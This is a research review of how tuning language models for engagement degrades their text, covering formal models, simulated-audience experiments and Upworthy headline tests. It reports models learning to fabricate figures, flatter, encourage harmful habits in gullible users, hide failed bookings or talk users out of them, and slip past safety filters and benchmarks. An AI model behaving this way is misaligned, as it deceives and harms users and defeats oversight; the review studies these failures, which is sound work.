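A platform can also fail its users when it aims only to serve them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a user with two decision-makers, an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2". The platform in the model tries to make users happy but can observe only how long they stay. It may therefore offer more of something because users consumed a lot of it, even though some of them wanted to stop.

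After each item, system 1 wants another with probability p, which the paper calls moreishness, and the user then continues without thinking. System 2 goes on getting something out of the session with probability q, the span. While system 2 is interested, each item brings an average value v, and it always costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. A session therefore has a worthwhile part, lasting 1/(1 − q) items on average, and a tail of p/(1 − p) items in which the user carries on only from impulse. Adding the two parts gives

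session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the worthwhile part lasts five items and brings a benefit of 10. The table shows what happens if the platform makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

| Moreishness p | Average session length | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
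| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

Engagement rises as the user's benefit shrinks, until the user foresees that a visit isn't worth it and stops coming. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in this situation the content with the longest sessions is the content that leaves the user with no benefit. An A/B test on session length would show repeated gains followed by a sudden collapse.

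Better content also lengthens sessions. If q rises to 0.9 with p at zero, the session doubles to ten items and the benefit doubles too. Session length alone can't distinguish this increase from a harmful one. Engagement is a good guide when little of the content is moreish and all of it has about the same value per item.

Engagement can also diverge from benefit without impulse, when content holds people because it takes them longer to get what they came for, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would do. Suppose a platform pads its material so that q rises from 0.8 to 0.9 but the value per item falls from 3 to 1.5. The session doubles to ten items, but the benefit halves to 5. This case is the closest to inflated text, because a padded answer needs no emotional appeal to keep a reader scrolling. Changing the business model, which is where Brady and Finkel locate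 the problem, would not be enough to fix it, since this platform isn't seeking advertising revenue.

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extends the model to repeated interactions, including those with chatbots. In one example, a therapy chatbot can prolong conversations by being affirming, even if that delays progress. Users can discourage this by refusing to engage, but they have to refuse often. If affirming conversations last 30 messages and useful ones 10, a user must turn down the affirming kind more than two times in three before the useful kind brings the system more engagement. Only users who look far enough ahead will find this worthwhile. Adding a button that signals "I don't want this" and takes a little effort to use makes it considerably easier for users to steer the system.

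### What training does to a generator

A language model tuned on engagement has no competing creators, only the standard objective of average reward minus a drift penalty. Write p_ref(y) for the probability that the reference model, the one before tuning, produces draft y, r(y) for the reward, and b for the penalty's weight (β earlier). For a single prompt, training looks for the probabilities p(y) that maximise

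Σ p(y) r(y) − b Σ p(y) log[p(y)/p_ref(y)],

subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. *Learning When to Think* (2026) gives the derivation in full. Add a multiplier λ for the constraint, differentiate with respect to p(y), and set the result to zero:

r(y) − b(log p(y) − log p_ref(y) + 1) + λ = 0.

Solving for p(y) gives

p*(y) = p_ref(y) exp(r(y)/b) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the total 1. Tuning thus multiplies each draft's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Physicists have long known the same formula as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. Real training only approximates this optimum.

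An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. A model writes one of three headlines. The plain headline has probability 0.90, a click rate of 3.0% and a quality of 8 out of 10. The vivid headline has probability 0.09, a click rate of 3.3% and a quality of 7. The fabricated headline has probability 0.01, a click rate of 3.6% and a quality of 2. The reward is the click rate in percentage points.

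| Setting | Plain | Vivid | Fabricated | Mean click rate | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 3.03% | 7.85 |
| Strong penalty, b = 1 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 3.05% | 7.78 |
| Weak penalty, b = 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 3.44% | 4.14 |
| Weak penalty, but only 2.8% click on the fabrication | 0.33 | 0.67 | under 0.01 | 3.20% | 7.33 |

With the weak penalty, clicks rise by about 13% and quality falls by nearly half. The penalty lowers the fabricated draft's score by b · log(0.90/0.01) relative to the plain draft's, because the reference model rarely writes the fabricated one. At b = 1 this difference is 4.5 percentage points, far more than the fabricated draft's 0.6-point advantage in click rate. At b = 0.1 it is only 0.45 points, so the fabricated draft scores higher overall.

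The last row has the same weak penalty, but readers have learned to distrust the fabrication. Quality falls only slightly, because the vivid draft now gets the most clicks. Strong optimisation therefore ruins the text only if the signal also rewards the fault.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) turn this into a general rule in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. The change in any trait of the text, such as accuracy or flattery, equals the covariance between that trait and exp(r/b) across the reference model's drafts, divided by Z. When optimisation is weak, the change is roughly the trait's covariance with the reward, divided by b. In the headline example, this approximation predicts a loss of 0.06 quality points at b = 1, close to the true loss of 0.07. At b = 0.1, it predicts a loss of 0.58, but the true loss is 3.71.

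The approximation fails because strong optimisation depends on the few drafts with the highest rewards. As Shapira and colleagues point out, a fault can therefore spread even if faulty drafts score worse on average, as long as a few score extremely well. Under the rule, however, if the reference model fabricated once in 10,000 drafts instead of once in 100, tuning at b = 0.1 would raise the share of fabrications to only about 1.5%.

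Rejection sampling behaves similarly, except that it depends on the order of the scores, not the gaps between them. If it kept the draft with the highest click rate out of 16, it would select the fabrication 15% of the time, and mean quality would be 6.4. With 100 drafts, it would select the fabrication 63% of the time, and mean quality would fall to 3.8.

The effects of gentle tuning can also accumulate over repeated rounds. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies a model that trains repeatedly on those of its own outputs that users picked. If users choose from a very large number of candidates each time, t rounds have the same effect as a single round of reinforcement learning with b = 1/t. Ten rounds at b = 1 would therefore have the same effect as one round at b = 0.1. The process is slower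 when users choose from few candidates, and mixing in original data each round keeps the model closer to its starting point.

In theory, making the latest model the new reference after each round is the same as using a weaker penalty from the start. In practice, these resets may work better than the theory predicts. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that the true reward held up significantly better with them.

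### When more optimisation stops helping

In the headline example the reward is the real click rate. In practice a developer usually has a reward model that predicts it, and training can exploit the errors in its predictions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) contains the classic measurements of this effect, made with models from the GPT-3 family. Because human judgements are expensive, Gao and colleagues replaced human judges with a large "gold" reward model. They trained smaller reward models on its scores, optimised a language model against those smaller models, and checked the results with the gold model.

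The gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score went on rising. For rejection sampling the gold score followed the curve

R = d(a − cd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and c are constants that depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = a/(2c), and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Larger reward models and more training data gave better results. The drift penalty acted only like stopping early and did not yield a better gold score at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. Over-optimisation also occurs in products, as with version 12 of the companion chatbot that Meta tuned for engagement.

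Random error in the reward model would not explain the fall. If the predicted reward is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high prediction still selects for a high true reward, only less efficiently. If noise makes up half the variance of the predicted reward, each unit of predicted gain brings half a unit of real gain, and the real gain never reverses. For quality to fall, either the errors must have an unusual distribution or the fault must raise the score, as fabrication does in the headline example.

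*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines how the distribution of a reward model's errors affects the usefulness of the text. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not very rare, a model can earn an enormous reward from a few outputs with extreme errors, while its text becomes no more useful. The penalty for drifting from the reference model remains small because the model stays close to it on average. If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to usefulness, relaxing the penalty makes the text more useful. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, which appeared to be light-tailed, but they doubt that real errors are unrelated to usefulness.

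This result suggests that the risk of this kind of failure depends on which engagement signal is used. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents it, and a click rate is bounded because it can't exceed 100%. Session lengths and share counts have no upper limit, so a few very long conversations or viral posts could dominate the average.

A reward that leaves out something valuable can do harm even if it measures everything else correctly. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a feed with four desirable attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. They compete for limited attention, so the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best feed has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the designer rewards only the first two and the others can fall to zero, the feed that maximises the reward has about 7.1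 of each rewarded attribute and none of the others, for a total of 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that updating the reward as the situation changes can prevent such losses.

Rewarding a chatbot for each turn of a conversation may have another flaw, because a turn is normally a means to solving the user's problem. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a case in which even a small reward for an intermediate step makes it optimal to stay at that step and never reach the goal.

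### How generating differs from ranking

A tuned model can write a fabricated headline itself, while a recommender can only show one that someone has already written. The formula for p* gives no probability to a text that had none before tuning, but language models give at least a little to almost any text.

Human creators and generators also face different costs. In the creator game, quality takes a lot of effort and gaming takes little. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) models a generated item as a costless draw from a fixed distribution, while a human creator bears a cost for each item. For a tuned generator, the drift penalty replaces the creator's cost, but it penalises text for being unfamiliar, regardless of its quality. Creators need to add quality along with tricks, but a tuned generator has no such requirement unless readers' reactions or the developer's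 other rewards impose one.

A generator can also write for one reader at a time. Suppose half the readers are credulous and click on the fabrication 3.6% of the time, while the other half are wary and click 2.8% of the time. If the model must write the same way for everyone, the average click rate on the fabrication is 3.2%, and at b = 0.1 the model fabricates about 3% of the time. If it can distinguish the two groups, it fabricates 60% of the time for credulous readers and almost never for wary ones. The overall rate is then 30%, ten times as high, although no reader's behaviour has changed. A human creator who makes one item for a whole audience can't do this.

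*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) models how users respond to flattering advice from an AI. In the model, users who correctly estimate how much the AI slants its answers towards them make the right allowance for the slant on average, but users who underestimate it do not.

A developer can counter these dangers with more control over the text than a platform that demotes bad posts, because the developer can put a penalty for fabrication into the reward. In the headline example, deducting 0.8 points from the fabricated draft's reward has exactly the same effect on the shares as if readers clicked on it at 2.8%. The penalty depends on detecting fabrications. If the detector misses half of them at random, tuning at b = 0.1 still produces fabrications 43% of the time, and the detector misses nearly all of these.

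The owner also puts its name to the text, whereas a platform can blame its creators. Reputation should discourage obvious fabrication, but it doesn't reliably reward the truth. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) models a company that wants its AI to look as reliable as it advertises to users who can check the answers. In this model, no pattern of checking makes truthful reporting the company's best policy. If users check all answers equally often, the best policy is to exaggerate, pushing answers away from what the user believes. If they check surprising answers sufficiently more often, which seems natural, the best policy in at least some cases is to tell them what they already believe. The company does this even though it gains nothing from agreement itself.

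### Predictions that data can test

The models disagree about how much harm to expect, but they make several predictions that experiments or company data could refute.

1. A fault should spread under tuning only if the reference model's own faulty drafts earn high rewards. Researchers can check this before training anything, by collecting a sample of drafts and measuring both the fault and the reward.
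2. Damage should grow with a weaker penalty, more rounds of tuning or more candidates per selection. It may also appear late, after an early period in which the text improves. Tests at a single, gentle setting could therefore miss it.
3. Faults that readers notice before they give the signal should spread less than faults they notice afterwards. Tuning on clicks should therefore harm accuracy more than tuning on ratings that people give after checking the facts. Experiments with simulated audiences can test this only if the simulated readers notice what real ones would.
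4. Tuning with knowledge of the individual reader should produce more faults than tuning on the average reader, with the increase concentrated among those who reward them.
5. On ranked platforms, items with more tricks should also tend to have higher quality. Among drafts from one tuned generator, there is no general reason to expect this.
6. If impulse outlasts interest (p greater than q), satisfaction after a session should eventually fall as sessions get longer. If interest outlasts impulse, it should eventually rise. Kleinberg and colleagues propose this as a survey test for platforms, and a chatbot company could run it by comparing session lengths with ratings from the same users.

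## Laboratory experiments that train models on audience reactions

The formal models predict that tuning makes a fault more common when the audience rewards it. Researchers can test this by training a language model on an audience's reactions and comparing its text before and after. Human readers would have to judge tens of thousands of drafts, and some of the faults could harm them, so most experiments use a second language model to simulate the readers. The results therefore depend on how closely the simulated readers' tastes match real people's.

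### Competing for likes, sales and votes

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tuned two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over simulated shoppers, voters and social media users. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronic goods, campaign statements from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and 1,024 for testing. El and Zou instructed the models to aim for both success and honesty. On social media, for example, the model had to aim for the most likes "while staying faithful to the facts".

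The model wrote two versions for each training item. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then played 20 readers in turn, each with a short biography. The two biographies El and Zou print describe film characters, Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*. Each reader wrote some thoughts and picked the version they would like, buy or vote for. The readers saw the two texts but not the article or product description they were based on, so they couldn't check a claim against its source.

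El and Zou compared two ways of learning from these reactions. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the version that most readers chose, which makes it rejection sampling with only two candidates. Text feedback also trains the model to predict the readers' comments, because these may reveal which parts of a pitch worked. For an item a, with versions m₁ and m₂ and comments t₁ to t₂₀, the loss is

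loss = −log π(winner | a) − λ Σᵢ log π(tᵢ | a, m₁, m₂),

where π is the probability that the model gives to a text and λ, which El and Zou set to 1, is the weight of the comments. With λ at zero, this is rejection fine-tuning.

In the test, simulated readers chose between the tuned model's text and the original model's. El and Zou report the excess win rate, which is the tuned model's share of the choices minus 50%. The "7.5% engagement boost" in their abstract therefore means that readers preferred the tuned Qwen model's post 57.5% of the time, not that its posts got 7.5% more likes. Llama's posts gained only 2 to 3 points. On the sales task, Llama gained about 6 points with either method and Qwen gained almost nothing.

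A larger model, GPT-4o, then checked every text for faults. For "disinformation", it checked only whether the text introduced numbers or other quantitative claims that weren't in the source. One article reported that a bombing in Quetta had killed at least 78 people, and a post written after training with text feedback gave the toll as 80. The original model's post gave no figures, so it couldn't fail this test. A text with an invented quotation or an exaggerated adjective would also pass. For populism, GPT-4o checked for phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken". For sales, it checked for unfair or deceptive practices, such as calling a watch case silicone when the product description doesn't mention silicone.

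The table gives the share of texts with each fault, with the relative change in brackets.

| Fault | Model | Original | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57%) | 1.27% (+40%) |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+6%) | 2.60% (+14%) |
| Elections: populist language | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% (+13%) | 29.87% (+12%) |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% (+6%) | 24.97% (+9%) |
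| Elections: unsupported numbers | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22%) | 7.23% (+27%) |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26%) | 6.41% (+26%) |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% (+6%) | 1.86% (+16%) |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% (+27%) | 1.37% (+40%) |
| Social media: unsupported numbers | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139%) | 4.79% (+189%) |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−15%) | 5.53% (−29%) |

Most of the faults became more common, but several of the relative changes look much larger than the absolute ones. The abstract reports a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, which is an increase from about 17 to 49 posts in 1,024. The 14.0% rise it reports in deceptive marketing is three or four more pitches. Llama's posts contained unsupported numbers less often after tuning, even though readers liked the posts more.

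The abstract also combines results from different experiments. It reports Llama's 6.3% gain in sales after rejection fine-tuning alongside the 14.0% rise in deception after text feedback. The corresponding rise in deception after rejection fine-tuning was 5.7%. For elections, it combines Llama's gain in votes after text feedback with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism after rejection fine-tuning. Only the social media figures all come from the same model and training method. The abstract that El and Zou presented at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, combines the results in the same way.

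People checked 20 texts for each fault and mostly agreed with GPT-4o, although it missed four of ten cases of unsafe encouragement. The check was too small to show how many of the few texts GPT-4o flagged were false alarms.

### Whether the faults won the votes

El and Zou describe a trade-off in which the model becomes less honest as it gains an audience. But the invented numbers can explain only a small part of Qwen's success on social media. Tuning added them to about 3.1% of its posts. Even if each of those posts had won every vote instead of half, the win rate would have risen by only 1.6 points, and it actually rose by 7.5. Most of the gain must have come from other changes to the writing, possibly a more emotional tone or more emphasis, but the five questions didn't cover tone or length.

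The gains and the faults did not always go together. After tuning, Qwen misrepresented products more often but sold hardly any more of them. Llama's posts won more likes after tuning and contained fewer unsupported numbers. El and Zou report a strong positive correlation between gains and faults in eight of ten cases, but each correlation is based on only the original model and its two tuned versions.

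The readers' choices alone also can't easily explain the size of Qwen's increase. Picking the better of two drafts can at most double the share of a rare fault, because the winner can contain the fault only if at least one draft did. Qwen started with unsupported numbers in 1.66% of its posts, so a model that imitated the winners perfectly would have put them in at most 3.3%, but Qwen reached 3.97% with rejection fine-tuning. Either fine-tuning changed the model's writing regardless of which drafts won, or the starting figure was low by chance. El and Zou didn't test a copy tuned on randomly chosen drafts, which would help to separate these explanations.

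El and Zou's appendix suggests that chance affected the results. They repeated the experiments with readers described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The original models were the same and had not been tuned to either audience, so their rates of unsupported numbers on social media should have been about the same as before. But Qwen now started at 2.70% and Llama at 5.86%. With text feedback, Qwen again reached 4.79%, now a rise of 77%, while its rate fell slightly with rejection fine-tuning. Llama's rate fell with both methods. Across the two audiences, tuning made unsupported numbers more common in three of eight comparisons, all with Qwen.

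Populist language and misrepresentation increased more consistently, rising in all eight comparisons, though misrepresentation often rose by only a few pitches. El and Zou suggest that populist and exaggerated language appeals to almost everyone, but that the appeal of invented facts depends on details of a reader's life that a demographic profile leaves out.

In one test with real people, El and Zou recruited 40 participants online and showed them pairs of pitches for 49 products, one by the original Llama model and one by the version tuned with text feedback. The 38 participants who passed attention checks chose the tuned model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, very close to the 55.9% it got from the simulated shoppers. The significance test treats all 925 choices as independent, although they came from 38 people judging the same 49 products, so it probably overstates the certainty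 of the result.

The result is good evidence that simulated shoppers can predict which sales pitches people find appealing, but it isn't evidence that people reward deception. At a misrepresentation rate of 2.6%, only one or two of the 49 tuned pitches would have misrepresented anything, too few to affect the total much. El and Zou didn't run a similar test for votes or likes.

### Users who give a thumbs-up to bad advice

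In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) made simulated users favour bad answers, whereas El and Zou had not instructed their readers to prefer dishonest text. They studied whether reinforcement learning would exploit this preference. They call such users "gameable", meaning that harmful behaviour can win their approval.

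| Setting | What the gameable users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a habit such as gambling or drinking | Encourage the habit |
| Booking tickets | Hearing no mention of a failed booking | Claim success, or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice on a risky act | A pleasant experience after taking the risk | Leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even extreme views |

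Each simulated user rated the conversation from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on both with Kahneman–Tversky Optimisation (KTO), a method that learns from separate good and bad examples instead of paired ones. They then collected new conversations with the updated model and repeated the process. The users' opening messages came from a pool of about 128,000, so the model couldn't succeed by memorising cases.

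The original model had safety training and behaved acceptably in most settings, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit considered selling medicines from work to pay for tickets. The tuned model called the plan clever and gave advice on avoiding detection. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed similar behaviour, so the effect was not limited to Llama or to models of its size.

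Few real people would reward such a reply, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share of gameable users in the therapy setting. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It identified them from notes about the user's character, which described some people as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The formal models predict this pattern when a generator can tell its readers apart.

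The model learned the harmful behaviour even when the notes didn't mention gullibility. When half the users were gameable and the only clue was that they liked red while the others liked blue, it learned the behaviour faster. In another version, the two groups began with identical messages and the model could distinguish them only by their later replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of those with the others, who would not have rewarded bad advice.

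The selection step may help explain why so few users were enough. The published algorithm ranks all conversations together and keeps the top 6.25% as positive examples. If gameable users give the highest ratings, 2% of the population can supply almost a third of those examples. A product could have the same problem if its most easily pleased users press the thumbs-up button most often.

### Why safeguards only partly worked

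Williams and colleagues tried two precautions that a developer might take. Mixing standard safety data into every round of training, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. They also had GPT-4o-mini judge the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tested several versions of this filter, including ones that used a written set of principles, a five-point scale of harm, or the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every case.

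In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful because it learned from the borderline cases that the judge let through. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from falsely confirming bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of them instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Although the judge had access to the failed booking and was told that hiding an error was deceptive, it missed many of these cases, so the model was still rewarded for them.

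Standard tests often didn't reveal the harmful behaviour either. The tuned models often scored about the same as the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and when 2% of users were gameable, the scores didn't differ from the original's. In the therapy setting, adding safety data improved the scores without making the model much safer for gameable users. To detect the behaviour, testers would have had to try conversations like those in training, with the cues that triggered it.

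This is stronger evidence on safeguards than El and Zou's study, which relied on an instruction to stay truthful. But it comes from settings designed to reward the faults. The booking tool always failed, and in the advice setting people who took a foolish risk were always happier afterwards, which Williams and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. Production systems also combine user feedback with rewards for correctness and safety, which this training lacked. The ratings carried a small penalty for length, so the experiment doesn't test whether user approval makes answers longer.

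Williams and colleagues reply that their argument needs only a small minority of real users to give such feedback. Other studies make it plausible that some users do so for flattery, though not for theft or drug use. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that users prefer sycophantic answers. According to *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), Meta's engineers decided against using models of real user signals directly in reinforcement learning, partly because these models favoured verbose replies and flattery. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), tuning on real users' reactions raised positive feedback in live A/B tests but also gave the model ways to game the reward.

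*Machine Bullshit* (2025) examines whether a model tuned for users' immediate satisfaction becomes worse at judging what is true or merely stops reporting it. The researchers gave a model favourable, unfavourable or no information about a fact and recorded what it told the user. They measured the association between the information and the model's statements with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). Tuning lowered it from 0.575 to 0.269. The model's answers to multiple-choice questions suggested that its own estimate of the facts had not deteriorated as much. If so, a developer can't rely on tests of a model's knowledge to detect this kind of dishonesty.

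Models may also make false claims in competition without any such tuning. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), language models ran competing businesses and emailed one another in a setup that was not designed to provoke dishonesty. A classifier marked 12.6% of 2,583 emails as misaligned, mostly for false factual claims. Misaligned emails appeared in all 20 runs and were more common when a business had little stock left. El and Zou's untuned models also had instructions to win likes, so competition may already have caused some of the faults in their starting rates.

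### Training on popular posts

Engagement can also affect a model through the text it learns to imitate. The developer trains the model on posts that attracted readers for someone else, without rewarding the model for attracting readers itself.

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) gave four models extra pre-training on tweets. The "junk" tweets were shorter than 30 tokens and had over 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total. The control tweets were longer than 100 tokens and had none of these. Each set contained 1.22 million tokens, which is very little for pre-training. All the models then had the same brief instruction tuning, which restored some of their ability to follow requests. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the most sensitive of the four.

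| Test (scores from 0 to 100) | Original | After long, unpopular tweets | After short, popular tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions, with step-by-step reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 |
| Finding and combining information in long texts | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 |
| Risk of obeying harmful requests (lower is better) | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 |

Because the two sets differed in both length and popularity, Xing and colleagues also selected tweets by each property separately. The model scored 16.6 points lower on science questions after training on popular tweets than on unpopular ones, and 10.0 points lower after training on short tweets than on long ones. Popularity therefore seems to have an effect that length alone doesn't explain. Length mattered more on the other two tests, especially the one for harmful requests.

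Part of the damage came from the junk-trained model answering without reasoning first, which it did in 84% of its wrong science answers. More instruction tuning helped, but even after 50,000 examples the model scored 17.3 points below the original on science questions.

Xing and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini select junk tweets for their superficial or sensational content, and these did less harm than the junk selected the first way. The science score was 67.7 after training on them and 76.6 after training on tweets that GPT-4o-mini rated as good. Replacing a fifth of the junk tweets with good ones removed the difference.

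The effect of popular tweets also depended heavily on the conditions. When they made up 20% of the training text, Llama's scores on science and long texts were within a point of the control results. By comparison, fewer than 3% of tweets in the full collection had passed the popularity threshold. Another model, Qwen3-4B, lost about four points on science questions and less than one on long texts. Training Llama with a tenth of the learning rate, which makes each update smaller, cut the gap on long texts from about 19 points to 4. The most alarming result was a rise in Llama's score for psychopathy on a personality test, from 2 to 76 after training on the junk tweets. This is hard to interpret because the score also rose to 40 after training on the control tweets.

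Some of the harm may come from social media text in general. In *The Moltbook Files* (2026), models fine-tuned on posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, became less truthful, but so did models trained on the same amount of Reddit text. Xing and colleagues allowed for this by also using tweets as the control, and the control tweets lowered Llama's scores too.

Xing and colleagues found that the short, popular tweets were angrier and more negative than the long, unpopular ones. This has some bearing on what engagement rewards, but the comparison mixes length with popularity. About a fifth of the unpopular tweets were also near-duplicates, which may mean that many came from automated accounts. The researchers tested the model's reasoning, safety and personality but not its own posts, so their study doesn't show whether a model trained on popular tweets writes more sensationally.

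### What a simulated audience can stand in for

A simulated audience is well suited to testing how training responds to a known weakness. Williams and colleagues could set the share of gameable users at 2% and change one safeguard at a time, which would be impractical and perhaps unethical with real patients. Their conclusions about filters require only that some real users resemble the simulated ones, but an estimate of how much a product's text would deteriorate requires simulated users who are typical of real ones.

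By default, language models differ from typical readers. Developers train them to be helpful and pleasant, and *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) notes that they often avoid expressing opinions on controversial topics. When they imitate social media users, they can exaggerate. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), about 4% of real tweets by Democratic users contained a hashtag, compared with 35% of the tweets Google's Gemini wrote when imitating them. When Gemini had examples to follow, its share fell to 13%, but the share of its tweets with emojis rose from 15% to 32%, compared with 13% of the real tweets. A model that writes this way may also prefer such writing when it simulates a reader. El and Zou acknowledge that their simulated audience may have favoured text that matched its own style.

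The task El and Zou gave their readers also differs from using a feed. Each reader had to choose one of two posts, while a real user can scroll past both. Each choice stood alone, so readers misled by one post couldn't become more suspicious of the next. In the formal models, such learned distrust can determine whether a fabrication spreads. El and Zou expect that real users might penalise fabrications because they can draw on outside knowledge.

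Training the simulator on real behaviour should help with taste. The *Cookbook* reports that fine-tuning on social media data generally raised models' scores on a benchmark of human responses, but cautions that such benchmarks can be gamed. In *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026), fine-tuned models imitated individual users' comments well from only five to ten examples. The most ambitious version is *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026), whose simulator predicts whether a particular user will like, share, save, dislike or comment on an item. The simulator was trained on a Chinese-language dataset drawn from 2.5 million users and 636 million recorded reactions.

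Even a simulator trained this way learns only from items that people have already seen. As tuning moves the writing model towards new kinds of text, less of the simulator's training data is relevant, and the writing model can exploit the simulator's errors, as it can with any reward model. Developers with a large platform can check the results against real clicks, as Meta did with AdLlama, a model that writes advertisements.

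Researchers without access to a platform could still test the most important assumption here, that engagement rewards invented facts. They could repeat El and Zou's survey of 40 people with pairs of posts that differ only in an invented number. If people chose the false version more often, that would support the assumption. Asking them again after they had read the source article would measure how much of the false version's appeal depends on people not knowing that the number is invented.

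## Headlines, emails and advertisements written for clicks

Publishers, social networks and advertising companies can train models on real people's clicks instead of simulated people's choices. Headlines and subject lines are well suited to testing whether sensational writing gets more clicks, because they are short, a company can show them to thousands of people, and their wording can change while the story stays the same. However, most companies that ran such trials measured clicks without evaluating the writing.

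### What won clicks at Upworthy

Upworthy's editors often had to propose 25 headlines for a story, and the site tested the most promising ones on its visitors. Visitors saw the headline and sometimes an image, but not the article, according to *LOLA* (2024), a paper on choosing headlines with the help of language models.

Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, used these tests to find out whether negative words attract clicks. *Linguistic effects on news headline success* cites evidence that people generally favour positive language, but also that bad events leave stronger memories and impressions. Robertson and colleagues registered their hypotheses and methods before they had access to the main data. They then analysed 12,448 tests covering 53,699 headlines and about 2.8 million clicks. They used a standard dictionary to count positive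 and negative words, and compared headlines for the same story. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

These are relative changes. The average click-through rate was 1.39%, so one more negative word would raise clicks per 10,000 people from 139 to about 142. Length mattered more. A headline one standard deviation longer had about 4% higher odds of a click, compared with 1.5% for the same increase in the share of negative words. Negativity also explains little about the results of individual tests. In a test of four headlines about a child's reaction to some cartoons, the best and worst each contained one negative word. The best ended "But It Still Crushed Me" and drew clicks from 1.10% of visitors, while the worst included "Something Incredibly Troubling About The World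 We Live In" and drew 0.66%.

The most common negative words in the sample were "wrong", "bad" and "awful". These may be accurate for a story about an injustice, so a negative word is not necessarily sensational. The dictionary-based count includes them whether or not the article justifies them.

The archive also can't show how clickbait compares with sober news writing, because it contains very little sober writing. *How A/B testing changes the dynamics of information spreading* (2024) calls it a clickbait dataset "by definition", since Upworthy was trying to maximise clicks. A positive effect of negative words therefore means that Upworthy headlines with more of them tended to get more clicks than other Upworthy headlines. A 2024 correction to the archive reported a fault in the randomisation, so Jung and An left out all tests from late June 2013 to early January 2014. Robertson and colleagues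 published their study before the correction, so their estimates may include tests from those months. It is unclear whether removing them would change the result.

An editor would approve of some of the features that won clicks. In more than 30,000 experiments at Upworthy and the Washington Post, readers tended to click on simpler headlines with more common words, according to ScienceBlog's *Simple headlines attract more online news readers*. In a follow-up experiment, ordinary readers paid more attention to simple headlines, while journalists paid just as much attention to complex ones. Journalists may underestimate how much a plain headline helps. Robertson and colleagues also found that complexity lowered the click rate at Upworthy, but the effect was small and disappeared in one version of their analysis.

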